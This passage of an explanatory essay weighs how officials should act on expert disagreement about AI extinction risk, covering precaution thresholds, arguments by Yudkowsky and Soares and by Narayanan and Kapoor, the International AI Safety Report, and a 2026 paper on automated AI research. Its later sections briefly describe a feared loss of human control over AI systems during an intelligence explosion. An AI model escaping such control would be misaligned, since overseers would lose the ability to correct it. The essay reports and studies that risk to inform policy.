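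Suppose a stricter measure also halves the risk but costs $100 billion, perhaps because it delays useful products. The threshold rises to 20%, above even the worried group's figure, so an official who trusted that group completely still shouldn't adopt the measure. Ng expects AI to save lives by improving healthcare and making cars safer, and the harm from delaying such benefits counts toward *C*. Someone who considers extinction a far greater loss than $1 trillion will get a much lower threshold for both measures. But if the loss is large enough, the formula will justify almost any precaution against almost any danger, including the aliens in Ng's example.

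A minority warning has to meet some standard to count as serious, and a sensible one is that it describes a mechanism in enough detail for other people to find mistakes in it. Bengio told the MPs that there are computer science arguments for how each of the catastrophic scenarios could happen. Ng looked for such arguments and thought they came down to "it could happen". A government would probably learn more from asking both men to go through one scenario step by step than from counting their supporters.

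### Disagreement as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think experts' disagreement about AI risk is itself a bad sign. In "But experts don't all agree about the risks!", written for their book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't normally differ this much about how a machine works.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a scientific field's immaturity usually keeps people safe. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb, because building one requires knowing how it works. AI companies, however, grow their systems by training them, without understanding what goes on inside. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs in the same way. If two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warned of deadly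 radiation and the rest called the warning ridiculous, nobody would find the disagreement reassuring.

Their historical comparison is weaker. They write that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. That would have been agreement about what happens when states use such weapons, not about how a device behaves. A better example is the question Edward Teller raised in 1942, whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others could work out that it almost certainly would not, because they had a theory they could use to calculate how fast the heat would escape. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to show that a more capable system will stay under control, and that lack supports the claim that the field is immature.

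Disagreement among AI researchers doesn't show that AI systems are dangerous. If researchers in an immature field would probably disagree whether or not the danger was real, their disagreement is very weak evidence either way. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it doesn't establish their thesis, and they tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

Their point is stronger when applied to the burden of proof. If aircraft engineers disagreed about whether a new wing would hold, the regulator would ground the aircraft until the manufacturer showed that it would. Passengers wouldn't have to prove that it would break. A government that applied this rule to AI would delay a system while experts disagreed about its safety, whereas a government that waits for consensus before intervening would let it proceed. Which rule is right depends largely on how bad the worst plausible failure is, so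 a spelling checker can go on sale while experts disagree about it because its errors do little harm.

### Showing the range of opinion

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL want governments and journalists to stop looking for a single expert view. They write that the diversity of opinion among AI researchers should be "nurtured and made public". They object to surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, partly because such questions treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future.

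Their own survey suggests another reason to ask about more than catastrophe. Researchers agreed fairly widely on several questions that matter to legislators now:

- Two-thirds thought that developers of AI systems should answer for the effects those systems have.
- More than 65% wanted some restriction on training AI with publicly available text and images, either explicit permission or a right to opt out.
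- Almost all thought that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people.

These are mostly questions of value, on which computer scientists have no special authority. The first answer still deserves some attention because many of the respondents create such systems and would be accepting responsibility against their own interest.

Some researchers who know the probability surveys well also dislike them. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that he liked some of AI Impacts' questions but thought the survey focused on how much to worry. He would have preferred a careful analysis of the risks and policies to reduce them. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, complaining of "baseless speculation about human extinction" without any stated mechanism. Ng had made a similar complaint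 about the people he consulted.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against basing policy on estimates of existential risk in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no other event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physical laws, but nobody has such laws for AI. The third way is personal judgement. Forecasters can earn trust by being right about common events, but that is little evidence that they can tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments which restrict people's freedom owe them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's intuition about a probability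 isn't such a reason.

A government can't avoid the question entirely, because doing nothing also makes sense only if the risk is below some level. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters when an official applies the formula for precautions. An official who doesn't know whether *p* is 0.1% or 10% can't tell whether it is above 2%, and averaging the two estimates doesn't make either more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are worth having across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks, which help whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI.

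Officials sometimes hesitate to publish disagreement because they expect to lose public trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a single figure, such as an unemployment figure, and others saw the same figure with its uncertainty. The second group noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of as a numerical range. Experts contradicting each other about extinction is much more unsettling than a margin of error on unemployment, so the drop might be larger for AI. Still, the results are a reason to publish a range instead of a vague phrase such as "experts disagree".

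The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is an attempt to record disagreement among experts. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries and by the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. They wrote that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. The second edition, published in February 2026, also describes expert opinion on loss of control as divided.

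The first edition's senior advisers included Hinton and Russell as well as Narayanan and Dietterich, so people who give extinction probabilities helped with the same document as people who reject them. This was possible partly because the writers described the evidence without recommending policies. They also didn't say how many experts hold each of the three views on loss of control. A minister would probably want to know whether the people who find it implausible are half of the field or a handful, but can't tell from the document.

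### What the authors of the September 2026 paper share

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (more than 20 people in all) published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which makes recommendations. They consider what might happen if AI systems took over the research that produces better AI systems. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less.

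Their reasoning begins with figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that in August AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced systems. Since developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more workers, which could help build even better systems.

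The researchers expect that an intelligence explosion would bring breakthroughs in medicine and industry sooner, but also dangers. Society might not adapt in time to AI-enabled pandemics or cyberattacks, people might permanently lose control of the systems, and a company or state with a small lead might turn it into a decisive one. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports their warning that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent such an explosion.

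The authors agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and would be dangerous enough to prepare for now. Someone who thinks it 5% likely could sign that, as could someone who thinks it 60% likely. They also agree on three aims: governments should find out how far AI research has been automated, develop ways to steer and limit an explosion, and prepare society for the effects. Under each aim they list example measures, introduced by "such as". These range from requiring companies to report key indicators to "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth", which would cost far more. The summary doesn't show whether every author supports every measure.

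They also give a reason not to wait for wider agreement. Governments may run out of time to act once an explosion begins, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. In June 2023 Hinton wanted researchers to agree so that they could advise governments well. Three years later he was asking governments to prepare while researchers were still divided, a position closer to Bengio's.

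The Centre for the Governance of AI's page names authors from several disciplines but not from every school of AI. Hinton and Bengio are connectionists, and so in practice is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Andrew Barto helped to found reinforcement learning. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, made his name in probabilistic reasoning. Dawn Song works on computer security and machine learning. Others, such as the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek, don't belong to a school of AI. None of the named authors is best known for symbolic or hybrid research, though the page doesn't list everyone. LeCun took no part, HotNews.ro reports. The paper therefore shows agreement among company scientists, academics and people from outside computer science, but not between the old rival schools.

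Horvitz is perhaps the most interesting signatory because, as president of the AAAI, he commissioned the 2009 panel whose members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. He is an expert from outside the connectionist school, and he has now signed a warning about the same possibility. This doesn't mean that the panel was wrong on the evidence it had, and he may never have shared all of its doubts. According to InfoCom, he, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark all signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit their employers.

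Interviews from the year before suggest that transparency could win the widest support of any of the recommendations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Company and academic researchers differed in their views of explosive growth. The participants were also split over red lines (limits that developers must not cross), but almost all of them favoured transparency. The interviewers hand-picked the participants, so the results can't be taken to represent the profession, and they didn't sort them by technical school.

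Transparency is also the easiest measure to defend under any of the positions on expert disagreement. It is much less burdensome than a pause, so it passes the test for precautions even if the probability of disaster is low, and officials don't have to accept any particular estimate of the risk of extinction to support it. If companies had to report how much of their research AI systems do and how fast the results improve, sceptics and worried researchers would at least be arguing about the same numbers.
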